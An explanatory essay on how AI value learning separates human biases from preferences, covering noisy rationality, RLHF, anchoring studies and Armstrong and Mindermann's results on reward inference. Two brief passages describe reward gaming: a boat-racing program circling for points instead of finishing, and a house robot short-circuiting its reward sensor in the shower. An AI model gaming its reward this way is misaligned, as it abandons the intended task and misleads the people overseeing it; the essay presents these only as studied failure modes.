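# Telling biases from preferences when AI systems learn human values

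## How a system infers values from behaviour, and where mistakes enter

Value learning is AI research that tries to have machines infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of from a goal written by a programmer. Most of the evidence is behaviour, such as what people buy, how they drive, and which of two answers they click on. The approach is appealing largely because written goals can go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a program never finished the course because it could score higher by crashing round in circles. A system that learned the goal from people might avoid that kind of failure. But a system that learns from everything people do will also learn from their mistakes, unless it has some way of discounting them.

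That is harder than it sounds, because a mistake and an unusual taste can produce exactly the same act.

### The parts of the inference

A woman eats lunch in an office canteen, where she can take a salad or a doughnut. Her *reward function* represents her preferences by giving every situation or act a number for how much she values it, perhaps 3 for the salad and 1 for the doughnut. Her *policy* describes what she does in every situation, such as on a quiet Monday, when a colleague is watching, or when the salads have run out. If her choices vary within a situation, the policy also includes how often she makes each one.

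The *planner* is the map from a reward function to a policy. On Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, it holds all of a person's rationality, limits and biases. If a shopper always took what she valued most, her planner would be plain maximisation, but her choice is also affected by hunger, the doughnuts next to the till and having decided in two seconds. Her planner includes all these effects. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R is the reward function and π is the policy.

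A system that watches the canteen observes samples of the policy π, but not the planner p or the reward function R. Any planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy form a *planner-reward pair*, which is one possible explanation of the behaviour. Say she takes the doughnut nine days in ten. She might value the doughnut more and slip on the tenth day, or value the salad more and grab whatever is nearest the till on the other nine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, always needs some assumption about the planner.

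A system could copy a person's policy without inferring their reward function. Researchers often prefer to infer the reward function when the system has to outperform the person, work in a new environment, or be open to inspection. A copied policy repeats every error in the original, and one learned from choices between salads and doughnuts is not much help in a canteen that serves soup.

When a friend asks the woman in the canteen what she wants for lunch, she says salad, but she takes the doughnut. Economists call what a person reports a *stated* preference and what an observer infers from the person's choices a *revealed* preference. Either can be misleading, since she may say salad because it is the respectable answer, or take the doughnut because it is there. A system that learns only from choices infers that she prefers the doughnut and cannot detect the conflict with what she said.

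### Noisy rationality

The simplest assumption about the planner is that people choose optimally. It fails in the canteen at once, because a perfect maximiser who prefers the doughnut never takes the salad. So most work in inverse reinforcement learning uses a softer assumption, *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality: better options are chosen more often, though not always. The probability of choosing option a is

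P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b that are open to the person, a included. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, and it sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random. As it grows, she comes closer to always taking the best.

With only two options the formula simplifies, because the ratio of the two probabilities depends on nothing but the difference in reward:

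P(doughnut) / P(salad) = exp(β × (R(doughnut) − R(salad))).

The woman takes the doughnut 9 times in 10, so the ratio is 9. Taking logarithms gives β × (R(doughnut) − R(salad)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Her behaviour determines only this product of the rationality parameter, β, and the difference in value. If the engineers set β to 1, the system infers that the doughnut is worth 2.2 more to her than the salad. If they set it to 2, the inferred difference is 1.1, and at 0.5 it is 4.4. For any positive β, the system infers that she values the doughnut more.

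If the system's job is to order her lunch to maximise the reward it has inferred, it will order the doughnut every day, and she loses even the one salad in ten she used to manage by herself. The inferred strength of each preference also matters. Suppose she picks coffee over tea 73 per cent of the time, which at the same setting implies a reward difference of 1. The system will then treat getting a doughnut instead of salad as more than twice as important as getting coffee instead of tea, and will give up the coffee to get the doughnut.

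Noisy rationality handles some kinds of error well. Suppose a second customer really does value the salad 2.2 more, but picks up the wrong thing one day in ten because he is looking at his phone. Three lunches might give the system a wrong estimate of his preferences, but over a thousand it will record about nine hundred salads and settle close to the right answer. The formula allows for slips like his, which don't reverse the order of his preferences.

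More data will not correct the system's estimate of the woman's preference. Suppose she too values the salad 2.2 more, but gives in to the doughnuts by the till nine days in ten. The system will then estimate that she values the doughnut 2.2 more, an error of 4.4. The standard error falls from about 0.33 after 100 lunches to about 0.03 after 10,000, but the error of 4.4 remains. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on earlier experiments by Evans and colleagues, note that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that a recurring suboptimal action throws off inference that assumes noisy rationality.

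The same formula does a great deal of work in the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Engineers fit a reward model, which gives every response a number, to these comparisons, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give the standard link between the numbers and the annotators' choices:

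P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = logistic(β × (r(1) − r(2))),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and r is the reward model's number. This is the canteen formula with two responses in place of two lunches. In practice engineers usually hold the rationality parameter constant across annotators and comparisons, which amounts to assuming that everyone is equally reliable about everything.

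Horter and colleagues use a puzzle from Tversky and Kahneman to show how inferring values from behaviour can go wrong. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned with social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If three in four annotators prefer a response that makes this error, a reward model with its rationality parameter set to 1 will score that response ln 3, or about 1.1, above the correct one, and training will then push the language model towards the error.

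Horter and colleagues describe this as a gap between the preferences a person expresses and the underlying preferences they would express without the bias. They acknowledge assuming that the underlying preferences exist. A famous anchoring experiment gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

### The digits experiment

*Anchoring* occurs when a number someone has just seen pulls their later estimate or price towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. Most early research was about estimates of facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) applied anchoring to prices.

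In one experiment, 55 MBA students saw six products with an average retail price of about $70, without being told the prices. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The answers determined real purchases. A random device selected whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count, and the rules for the stated maximum made honesty the best strategy.

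The students' average maximum bids, in dollars, rose with their digits:

| Digits, by fifth of the class | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine | Design book | Belgian chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8.64 | 16.09 | 8.64 | 11.73 | 12.82 | 9.55 |
| Second | 11.82 | 26.82 | 14.45 | 22.45 | 16.18 | 10.64 |
| Middle | 13.45 | 29.27 | 12.55 | 18.09 | 15.82 | 12.45 |
| Fourth | 21.18 | 34.55 | 15.45 | 24.55 | 19.27 | 13.27 |
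| Highest | 26.18 | 55.64 | 27.91 | 37.55 | 30.00 | 20.64 |

On every product, the fifth of participants with the highest digits bid between two and three and a half times as much as the fifth with the lowest, though bids for both wines dipped in the middle of the range. The correlations between digits and bids ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52.

The bids were still orderly. More than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues explain how order can follow from an arbitrary start. A student whose social security digits are 25 might find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for the average wine, and any price from $10 to $50 for the rare one. If she agrees, for whatever reason, to buy the average bottle at $25, consistency requires her to price both wines above $25 and the rare wine above the average one. Her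 choices may satisfy every test of rational consistency that economists apply to revealed preferences, even though the level of her prices came from her social security number.

The students may not have known what the goods were worth, so the researchers ran a second experiment with something that has no market price, an unpleasant high-pitched tone. 132 people first heard 30 seconds of it. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need for tones of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, though both had heard the same noise.

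A system that inferred rewards from the keyboard bids without knowing the digits would conclude that some students like keyboards three times as much as others. With the digits, it would predict the bids better, but it would still have to decide how the digits affect them. They may distort a value that each student already had. Ariely and colleagues lean towards the view that the students had no precise value for a keyboard, or could not retrieve one, until somebody asked them for a price. If they are right, the system is trying to infer a number that did not exist before the question, although it can still learn that the students firmly prefer the keyboard to the trackball.

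The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak anchoring effects with common market goods and none with lotteries. Sugden, Zheng and Zizzo (2013), in *Not all anchors are created equal*, found anchoring only when they presented the number as a plausible price. Maniadis, Tufano and List reported a failure to replicate the experiment with the unpleasant tone, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old ones.

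Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, made the most careful attempt to resolve this for the digits procedure. They ran three new experiments and pooled the results with earlier ones. They found the effect again, but it was smaller than in the original study. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised bids by about 23 cents on average, and the pooled correlation was 0.27. Fudenberg and colleagues' null result was the exception among the studies they compared. Neither swapping the social security digits for random numbers nor running the study in a classroom instead of a laboratory explained it. The range of the anchors may be part of the explanation. For a box of chocolates, $25 was already more than about nine in ten people would pay, so anchors of $25 and $75 were both too high and had little chance of producing different bids.

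*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups at 0.825 standard deviations. This is a large effect, and it stays large after corrections for publication bias. But it shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number and when people have money at stake, and the digits experiment had both features. So although anchoring in general is about as well established as any finding in psychology, the threefold difference in bids is less secure, and Yoon and colleagues' 23 cents in the dollar is the better figure to use.

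### Three prices for a box of chocolates

For value learning, what people think of the effect matters at least as much as its size. In *Three anchorings*, Stuart Armstrong observes that almost everyone who hears about the digits experiment calls the result a bias. Nobody argues that people value naming prices close to a number they have just heard, although a reward function that included this preference would fit the bids well. He then compares the experiment with two other cases. He had run no experiment on either, so both the price differences and people's judgements of them are his predictions.

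In one of Armstrong's cases, two vendors offer the chocolates, and one of them is very rude. Armstrong is confident that people will pay the polite vendor more, but he expects disagreement about whether this is a bias. The vendor's manners don't affect the quality of the chocolates, but there are arguments that manners ought to count in dealings between people. In the other case, the chocolates are sold in the same way, but one batch is delicious and the other disgusting. People will pay more for the delicious batch. He expects almost everyone to agree that this is not a bias, and points out that "taste" is a loose synonym of "preference".

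Suppose that the price moves from $10 to $15 in all three cases. In each record, one detail changes and the person pays $5 more. A system that relied on noisy rationality would have no basis for treating the cases differently, so it would put all three differences into the reward function. People would remove the first, disagree about the second and keep the third. They can't be going by the size of the effect, which is the same each time. They also can't be asking only whether the detail changes the chocolates, because neither the random number nor the vendor's rudeness does, yet many people would defend paying less to a rude vendor. This leaves open what rule they are using.

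## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

People call it a bias when a random number changes the price someone will pay, and a preference when a better taste does. To make that distinction, they have to add something that isn't in the prices, and a toy auction gives an idea of how much.

### Six explanations of four bids

In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines someone bidding for chocolate in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so her best strategy is to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. Before she bids, the auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" or dark chocolate as "sour", and mentions a random number that is either high or low.

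Some illustrative prices help. Suppose milk chocolate is worth £5 to her and dark chocolate £3, and that a high number raises her bid by £1 while a low number lowers it by £1. She then makes these four bids:

| | High number | Low number |
|---|---|---|
| Milk ("sweet") | £6 | £4 |
| Dark ("sour") | £4 | £2 |

The natural explanation is that she prefers milk chocolate and suffers from anchoring. She would also bid the same, without making any mistake, if she enjoyed naming prices close to a number she had just heard and that enjoyment was just strong enough to move her bid by £1.

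She might not even prefer milk chocolate. Suppose dark is worth £5 to her and milk £3, but the word "sweet" adds £2 to her bid and the word "sour" takes £2 off. Without the random number she would bid 3 + 2 = £5 for milk and 5 − 2 = £3 for dark, and with it she makes the same four bids as before. The effect of the words could be a bias, or it could be part of what she values, if she really enjoys chocolate more when someone has called it sweet. Armstrong compares this to a placebo, which can work to some extent even on a patient who knows it is a placebo.

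That makes six planner-reward pairs with one policy:

| Pair | Chocolate she prefers | Effect of the number (±£1) | Effect of the words (±£2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milk | Bias | None |
| 2 | Milk | Preference | None |
| 3 | Dark | Bias | Bias |
| 4 | Dark | Preference | Bias |
| 5 | Dark | Bias | Preference |
| 6 | Dark | Preference | Preference |

A system that only had to predict her bids could use any row, but a system that had to buy her chocolate would need the right one, because the best purchase depends on the row. It should buy milk on rows 1 and 2, and dark on rows 3 to 6. On rows 5 and 6 it should also describe the dark chocolate as something nicer than "sour", because a pleasant description is worth £2 to her. On every row where the number's effect on her bid counts as a preference, it would please her by reading out a number whenever she was about to name a price.

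Experimental auctions leave similar room for interpretation. Ivanova-Stenzel and Seres (2019), in *Are Strategies Anchored?*, used first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, so bidders have to think about what their rivals will do. Announcing a random group identification number made people bid more. The researchers show that this could be a rational response to biased beliefs. If so, the error is in the bidders' beliefs and their tastes are unaffected.

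### Any reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a much more general result. In their model, a person moves between situations and picks from a finite set of acts, and each act leads to new situations with fixed probabilities. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and for convenience the policy specifies a single act for each situation. For example, the woman in the canteen might always take the doughnut when alone and the salad when a colleague is watching.

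They then give the observing system an accurate model of the environment and her whole policy π, including what she would do in situations that have never come up. The system can already predict her behaviour perfectly, so watching her would add no information. It only has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that turns every reward function into π. For example, suppose R gives 1 to getting rained on and 0 to everything else, and the planner makes a person choose doughnuts when alone and salads in company, whatever the person values. Together, they fit the woman's behaviour perfectly.

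The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so from at least one reward function. Observation can therefore rule out some planners, but no reward functions.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe this as an instance of the is-ought problem. David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption. Here the behaviour is what is, and the reward function, which the system will try to maximise, stands for what ought to be. They also express the gap as a missing term in a probability calculation. To learn about R from π, a system needs to know how probable the behaviour would be under each reward function:

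P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. P(p) is the probability that the system gives each planner before it observes anything. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined.

The woman who takes the doughnut nine days in ten shows how much depends on P(p), even with just two possible planners. With the faithful planner, she takes whichever lunch she values more nine days in ten. With the till planner, she takes the doughnut nine days in ten whatever she values. The system starts with even odds on which lunch she values more. If its engineers give the faithful planner a prior probability of 90 per cent, the system ends up assigning a probability of about 91 per cent to her valuing the doughnut more. If they give the till planner 90 per cent instead, that figure is about 53 per cent. Observing ten thousand more lunches would not change either result.

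Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption about what counts as reward or rationality a *normative assumption* if it cannot be learned from observation. Noisy rationality is one, because it puts all the probability in P(p) on a single kind of planner.

What people say doesn't solve this problem by itself, because talking is also behaviour. If the woman says she wishes she ate more salad, that remark is part of her policy π. The planner that turns every reward function into π therefore produces the remark even when the reward function only values being rained on. A system that treats her remarks as evidence about her values is assuming that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That may well be a good assumption, but the system can't infer it from the remarks.

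### Why another experiment does not settle it

A natural follow-up to the auction seems to be an experiment in which the bidder chooses the number herself. If she enjoys naming prices close to the number, she should choose a low number, since she can then have that pleasure while bidding less. If she has an anchoring bias and knows it, she should choose the price she was going to bid anyway, such as £5 for milk chocolate, so that the number doesn't change her bid. If she has the bias but doesn't know it, she will think the number is irrelevant and may choose at random.

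Suppose she chooses £5, which most people would take as good evidence of a bias. Armstrong points out that we can still explain her choice as fully rational by adding to her reward function a preference for naming numbers close to her real valuation when somebody asks her to choose one.

Armstrong thinks that addition seems contrived because people already assume a lot about bidders. They assume bidders treat money as fungible, want more of it and are fairly efficient at getting it. They also assume a bidder either can spot and remove the anchoring or believes the number doesn't matter. He thinks these assumptions are true of humans and that an AI system should use them. But the system won't get them from observation, so somebody has to put them in. Similarly, the designer of an experiment that replaces "sour" with "full-bodied" has to know already that one word has worse connotations than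 the other.

Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion more directly. The policy π includes what the bidder would do in every experiment anyone could run. An experiment can teach a system more about π, but the theorem holds even when all of π is known.

Experiments on biases are still worth running in practice, because researchers use assumptions to interpret the results. If the bidder's tastes and her way of deciding stay the same between auctions, and the reward function can't contain special rules for experiments, then the number she chooses is informative.

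### How badly the system could do

A system that can't identify the reward function may not be able to find a policy that is reasonably safe whichever reward function is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) had already shown such a limit for a related problem, in which a robot observes a reward signal that may be corrupt. For instance, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward reading. Staying there turns out badly if the shower reading is false. Baking cakes instead turns out badly if the cake reading is false and the shower reading is correct. The robot has no way of choosing between them without further information.

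Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to human behaviour. In their version, the planner corrupts the policy that would be best for the person, and the system observes the corrupted policy.

Performance here means *regret*, the reward the system misses by not knowing the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst available policy. The proof matches each possible reward function with its reverse and shows that both can produce the same observations. The system must therefore act the same way in both cases, and any reward it gains in one it loses in the other.

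Suppose the system orders 100 lunches for the woman in the canteen, and either a salad is worth 1 point to her and a doughnut 0, or the other way round. If the system orders 70 salads and 30 doughnuts, it loses 30 points in the first case and 70 in the second. If it orders only salads, it might lose all 100. Its safest plan is to order 50 of each, which loses 50 points in either case, half the maximum. The system could choose this plan without having observed what she eats.

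This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that a real system would do this badly. It is also unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues remark about their own theorem, because if any corruption is possible, the observations have no connection with the truth.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that favouring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, doesn't help here. This is the standard way round other theorems of this type in machine learning, which researchers call no-free-lunch theorems. It would seem likely to help here too, since a planner that turns a love of rain into a routine of doughnuts and salads looks like a needlessly complicated explanation of what someone eats for lunch.

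They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They then describe three planner-reward pairs that fit any policy but that nobody would accept as an account of a person, and call these pairs *degenerate*.

The indifferent pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that turns every reward function into π. On this account, the woman follows her routine at lunch and doesn't care about anything.

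In the greedy pair, the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever π prescribes in each situation and 0 to everything else. So she values taking the doughnut when alone and the salad in company, and she gets what she values every time.

The anti-greedy pair negates both halves of the greedy pair. Under this pair, she hates everything she does and always picks the act she hates most.

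These pairs would be very bad guides for an assistant. With the indifferent pair, the assistant would have no reason to prefer one lunch over another. With the greedy pair, it would preserve all her habits, because it would consider nothing she does a mistake. With the anti-greedy pair, it would try to stop her from doing anything she currently does.

All three also take little code to describe, given a program for any pair that fits the behaviour, including the one that sensible people would endorse. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives π. For the indifferent pair, a line or two of code defines a planner that always outputs π, and the reward function is zero. For the greedy pair, another line or two defines a reward function that scores 1 for following π, and the planner only has to search for the highest score. Adding two minus signs to the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy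 pair.

The construction works from any starting pair, including the simplest. If the shortest program for any pair that fits is a million bits long, and the extra lines add at most 300 bits, then no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,300 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 is the general result that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit, within a constant c.

Proposition 8 concerns a different problem. Every planner p has a negative, −p, which treats a reward function R as p would treat −R. The pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel, and it is about as simple. So for any sensible account of what the woman wants, there is another of similar length in which she wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against her own wishes.

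### What is proved and what is conjectured

Neither proposition shows that Occam's razor leads to the wrong answer. Both are consistent with the sensible pair being the simplest of all, and the degenerate pairs being slightly longer because the shortest way to write them is to write out the sensible pair and add a few lines. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so a gap of 300 bits is enormous. If the degenerate pairs are longer in this way, the prior would give all three far less weight than the sensible pair.

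It would be less reliable against the negative pair, because a planner that looks for the highest score takes about as many symbols to write as one that looks for the lowest. Any difference in length would depend on details of the coding, which have nothing to do with what the woman wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann also need their Conjecture 9, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs that fit the behaviour. They can't prove it because they have no formal definition of a sensible pair, and anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem. They offer three qualitative reasons for believing it.

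One is the amount of detail that a sensible pair has to contain. It must determine how far anchoring moves each price, for each product and each person, and not just include the fact that anchoring exists. It must do the same for overconfidence, the planning fallacy and every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail. With the indifferent and greedy pairs, the gap between what she does and what would be best for her is always zero.

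They also argue that this detail goes beyond what is in the policy. People disagree about which choices are rational, both within and between cultures, and sometimes change their own minds. If two people can know everything about someone's behaviour and still divide it differently into preference and error, the division must contain information that the behaviour lacks.

Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour and haven't found one. The most explicit candidate is revealed preference, which assumes that people are rational. If someone fails to achieve something they could have achieved, it treats this as a sign that they didn't want it.

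These reasons aren't equally strong. Showing that the sensible pair is complex proves little by itself, because human behaviour is produced by a brain and is also extremely complex. The argument depends on how much complexity the pair adds to that of the behaviour. If a short program could derive a complete list of a person's biases from her policy, the pair would add almost nothing. The failure to find such a program is evidence that none exists, but people haven't found a short program for human behaviour either, and nobody concludes from this that there isn't a shortest one.

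The argument from disagreement seems the best of the three, but it shows only that people use different standards, and one of those standards might be the simple one. The conjecture is probably true, though much less certain than the theorems around it.

It would be easy to exclude the degenerate pairs explicitly, but Armstrong expects many other wrong explanations to lie between them and the correct one. His example is a person who is almost fully rational but has an anti-anchoring bias, which makes her name prices far from any number she has just heard. A model of this person, with rewards chosen to fit the observed bids, would probably still be shorter than a realistic model that includes all human biases.

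He also warns against trusting intuition about simplicity. "Thor is angry" sounds like a much simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, but only to a listener who already has a human mind and can use it to imagine an angry person. A program that simulated Thor would be far longer than one that solved the equations.

### Changing the measure of simplicity

Several objections accept the argument but propose a different measure. The most basic is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their informal claim is false in some languages, such as one designed to write the sensible pair as the single symbol "0" and every other pair with millions of symbols. They therefore restrict the result to languages in which the short operations really are short. This seems fair, because anyone who designed a language to favour the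 sensible pair would need to know beforehand which pair was sensible, so the design would itself be a normative assumption.

A second proposal is to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner looks slow on this measure, because it may have to run the whole policy once for every available act to find the one that scores 1. But the indifferent planner runs the policy only once, so it is about as fast as the policy itself and the problem remains. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs also remain a problem if the planner can read the reward function's code, since it can then detect the policy inside that code and run it directly. This part of the result is weaker because it depends on an extra condition and the proof is only a sketch.

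Limiting the complexity of only one half of the pair doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them. For example, the woman could be indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends, with the dividing line placed to balance the complexity of the two halves. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this might not be the simplest pair to meet the requirement, but they see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler. They add that most people who propose such requirements want to escape the theorem and have no independent reason to think that planners and rewards should be equally complex.

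In the reviews released by NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer complains that it makes strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans. The same reviewer notes that existing methods perform well enough in practice despite the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that these methods can perform well on many well-specified problems. But the methods usually succeed on tasks the demonstrator is good at, where assuming near-rationality does little harm, so their success is weak evidence about the canteen example.

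Another reviewer objected that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem, that the constant in the simplicity result had no upper limit and could be large, and that the argument relied on a strong assumption about the complexity of human biases. The authors' reply, mainly its explanation of that assumption, persuaded the reviewer to raise the score. A later version of the paper credits Everitt and colleagues with the regret bound and labels the complexity claim a conjecture. The concern about the constant remains, because "reasonable language" still means one in which the constant seems low enough.

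### Why physicists can leave such questions open

Physics also has theories that no observation could tell apart. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post defending the paper's conclusion, gives the example of general relativity and "Angel General Relativity", in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations predict. Most people would reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, but believing in them would make no practical difference, because an engineer who did would calculate the same orbits.

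Two planner-reward pairs that fit the same behaviour are equally good for a system that only makes predictions. The choice between them matters when the system acts to maximise the reward function. Commenters on the post give two examples. A man who drinks a lot of coffee may want it, or may wish he drank less but be unable to wake up without it. People who have never tried heroin would probably want more if they did, so a system could infer that they value heroin and are mistaken to avoid it. In both cases, competing explanations can predict the same behaviour, provided that the system adjusts its model of human irrationality to match, but a system that concluded that people value heroin would supply it to them.

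The same discussion includes an exception that supports the point. An agent that cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory of gravity it believed, because one of the theories includes angels.

A more serious objection to the comparison is that physicists also divide their explanations into two parts, laws and initial conditions, and could do so in absurd ways. For example, they could leave the initial conditions empty and make the laws a list of everything that ever happens. If simplicity is enough to rule out that list, it might be enough to rule out the indifferent planner. The list would also mislead people, since anyone who used it to work out when a ball would have landed if dropped from twice the height would conclude that it would have landed at the same moment.

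The objection does show that physical theories with identical predictions are not always harmless. But a physicist can drop another ball from twice the height, and a list of earlier results will not help predict what happens. The equivalent experiments on the woman in the canteen would be to move the doughnuts further from the till or give her an hour to decide. Her policy already specifies what she would do in each case. The system in Theorem 1 has her whole policy, including these answers, and still has no basis for ordering her lunch.

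### What remains uncertain when the planner is known

In most formal work on inverse reinforcement learning, researchers assume a planner and study how much behaviour then reveals about the rewards. Some ambiguity remains even then, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour of a person who chooses optimally. This ambiguity is harmless, because it doesn't affect which options she prefers.

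A less trivial ambiguity arises when acts have later consequences. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the result for a person who follows a version of noisy rationality that looks ahead. Take any function Φ that gives each situation s a number, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)],

where γ is the discount on the future and E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ in the next situation. Her policy stays exactly the same. For example, a reward function could credit the woman with 5 points whenever she is in the canteen, and charge her the discounted equivalent for every step that takes her there. The two always cancel, so her behaviour can't reveal whether they exist. No amount of data removes this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and acts.

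Observing the person in different environments can help. If the credit and the charge cancel in one building, they may fail to cancel in another where the corridors lead somewhere else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that what a system learns will transfer to new ones, even if it never fully identifies the reward function. But varied environments cannot be relied on to remove Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because the indifferent planner fits her behaviour in all the buildings at once.

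The problem is also worse for some of the planners people seem to have. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would wait 31 days for £110 instead of 30 days for £100. Standard models can't produce this reversal because they discount the future at a constant rate. It can be produced by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the rate is steeper for the near future. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the behaviour of planners of this kind generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward function to identify the policy that would be best for the person.

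All these results except the indifferent planner's depend on having the right type of planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers the case where the assumed model of decisions is wrong. The method still produces a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own. For example, if the woman in the canteen simply can't resist the doughnut at the till, the extra 2.2 of reward that the noisy-rationality model assigns to it is not part of her own reward function.

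## What kinds of thing are called biases

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a person's bias is the difference between her planner and a perfectly rational one. This definition covers anything that makes people choose badly, which is convenient for proving theorems. It is less helpful for writing a particular bias into a program, because different biases change different parts of a decision.

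### Where in a decision a bias acts

In 2021 Armstrong listed biases by what he calls their type signature, a programming term for the kind of object something is. The table gives the main entries, with invented examples from the canteen.

| Bias | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | The prediction of consequences | She thinks about how lunch will taste, but not about how sleepy she will be at three o'clock |
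| Noise | The rule for choosing between options | She values the salad more but sometimes picks up the wrong plate |
| Availability | The weight on information she already has | One bad salad last week counts for more than hundreds of good ones |
| Weakness of will | The weights on her preferences | Near the till, taste counts for three times as much as usual |
| Prejudice | Her preferences, by adding one she would rather not have | She avoids one cook's dishes because of his accent and wishes she didn't |
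| Anchoring | Her preferences on one reading, her method of estimating on another | She offers more for lunch after hearing a high number |

Even a preference that someone approves of can become a bias. People's preferences contradict each other, so anyone who combines them into a single reward function has to sacrifice some. If a sacrificed preference still affects what the person does, it counts as a departure from the reward function. Armstrong also counts feedback loops as biases, as when a recommender system keeps showing a man videos he agrees with and his views become more extreme. Here the bias is a change in his preferences over time.

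These differences matter because a model that can represent one kind of bias may be unable to represent another. Suppose the salad scores 1 for taste and 4 for health, and the doughnut scores 3 and 0. The woman's reward function adds the two scores, so the salad is worth 5 to her and the doughnut 3. Near the till, taste counts triple, so the salad scores 7 and the doughnut 9. With the rationality parameter at 1, she takes the doughnut about 88 per cent of the time.

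Noisy rationality can't produce this behaviour from her real rewards of 5 and 3. At any positive value of the rationality parameter, she would usually take the salad. Setting the parameter to −1 makes her take the doughnut 88 per cent of the time, but it also makes her choose badly everywhere else. Offered a fresh doughnut or a stale one that scores 1 for taste, she would take the stale one 88 per cent of the time. If her only problem were that she counts taste triple, she would take the fresh one more than 99 per cent of the time.

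A model that can only reweight taste and health can't represent a customer who avoids the salad because he wrongly believes it contains nuts. It might fit his lunch choices by lowering the weight on health, but it would then fail to predict that he will switch to salad once he sees the ingredients.

### Biases and preferences defined in terms of each other

If a bias is defined as the difference between someone's planner and a rational one, a system has to know her preferences, expressed as a reward function, before it can identify her biases. Taking the doughnut is a mistake if she values the salad more, but not otherwise.

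Many definitions of preference depend on a prior account of bias. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, in their defence of "libertarian paternalism", appeal to the choices people would make with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of self-control. A system that uses this definition has to identify a person's biases before it can identify her preferences. If biases are also defined in terms of preferences, the two definitions are circular.

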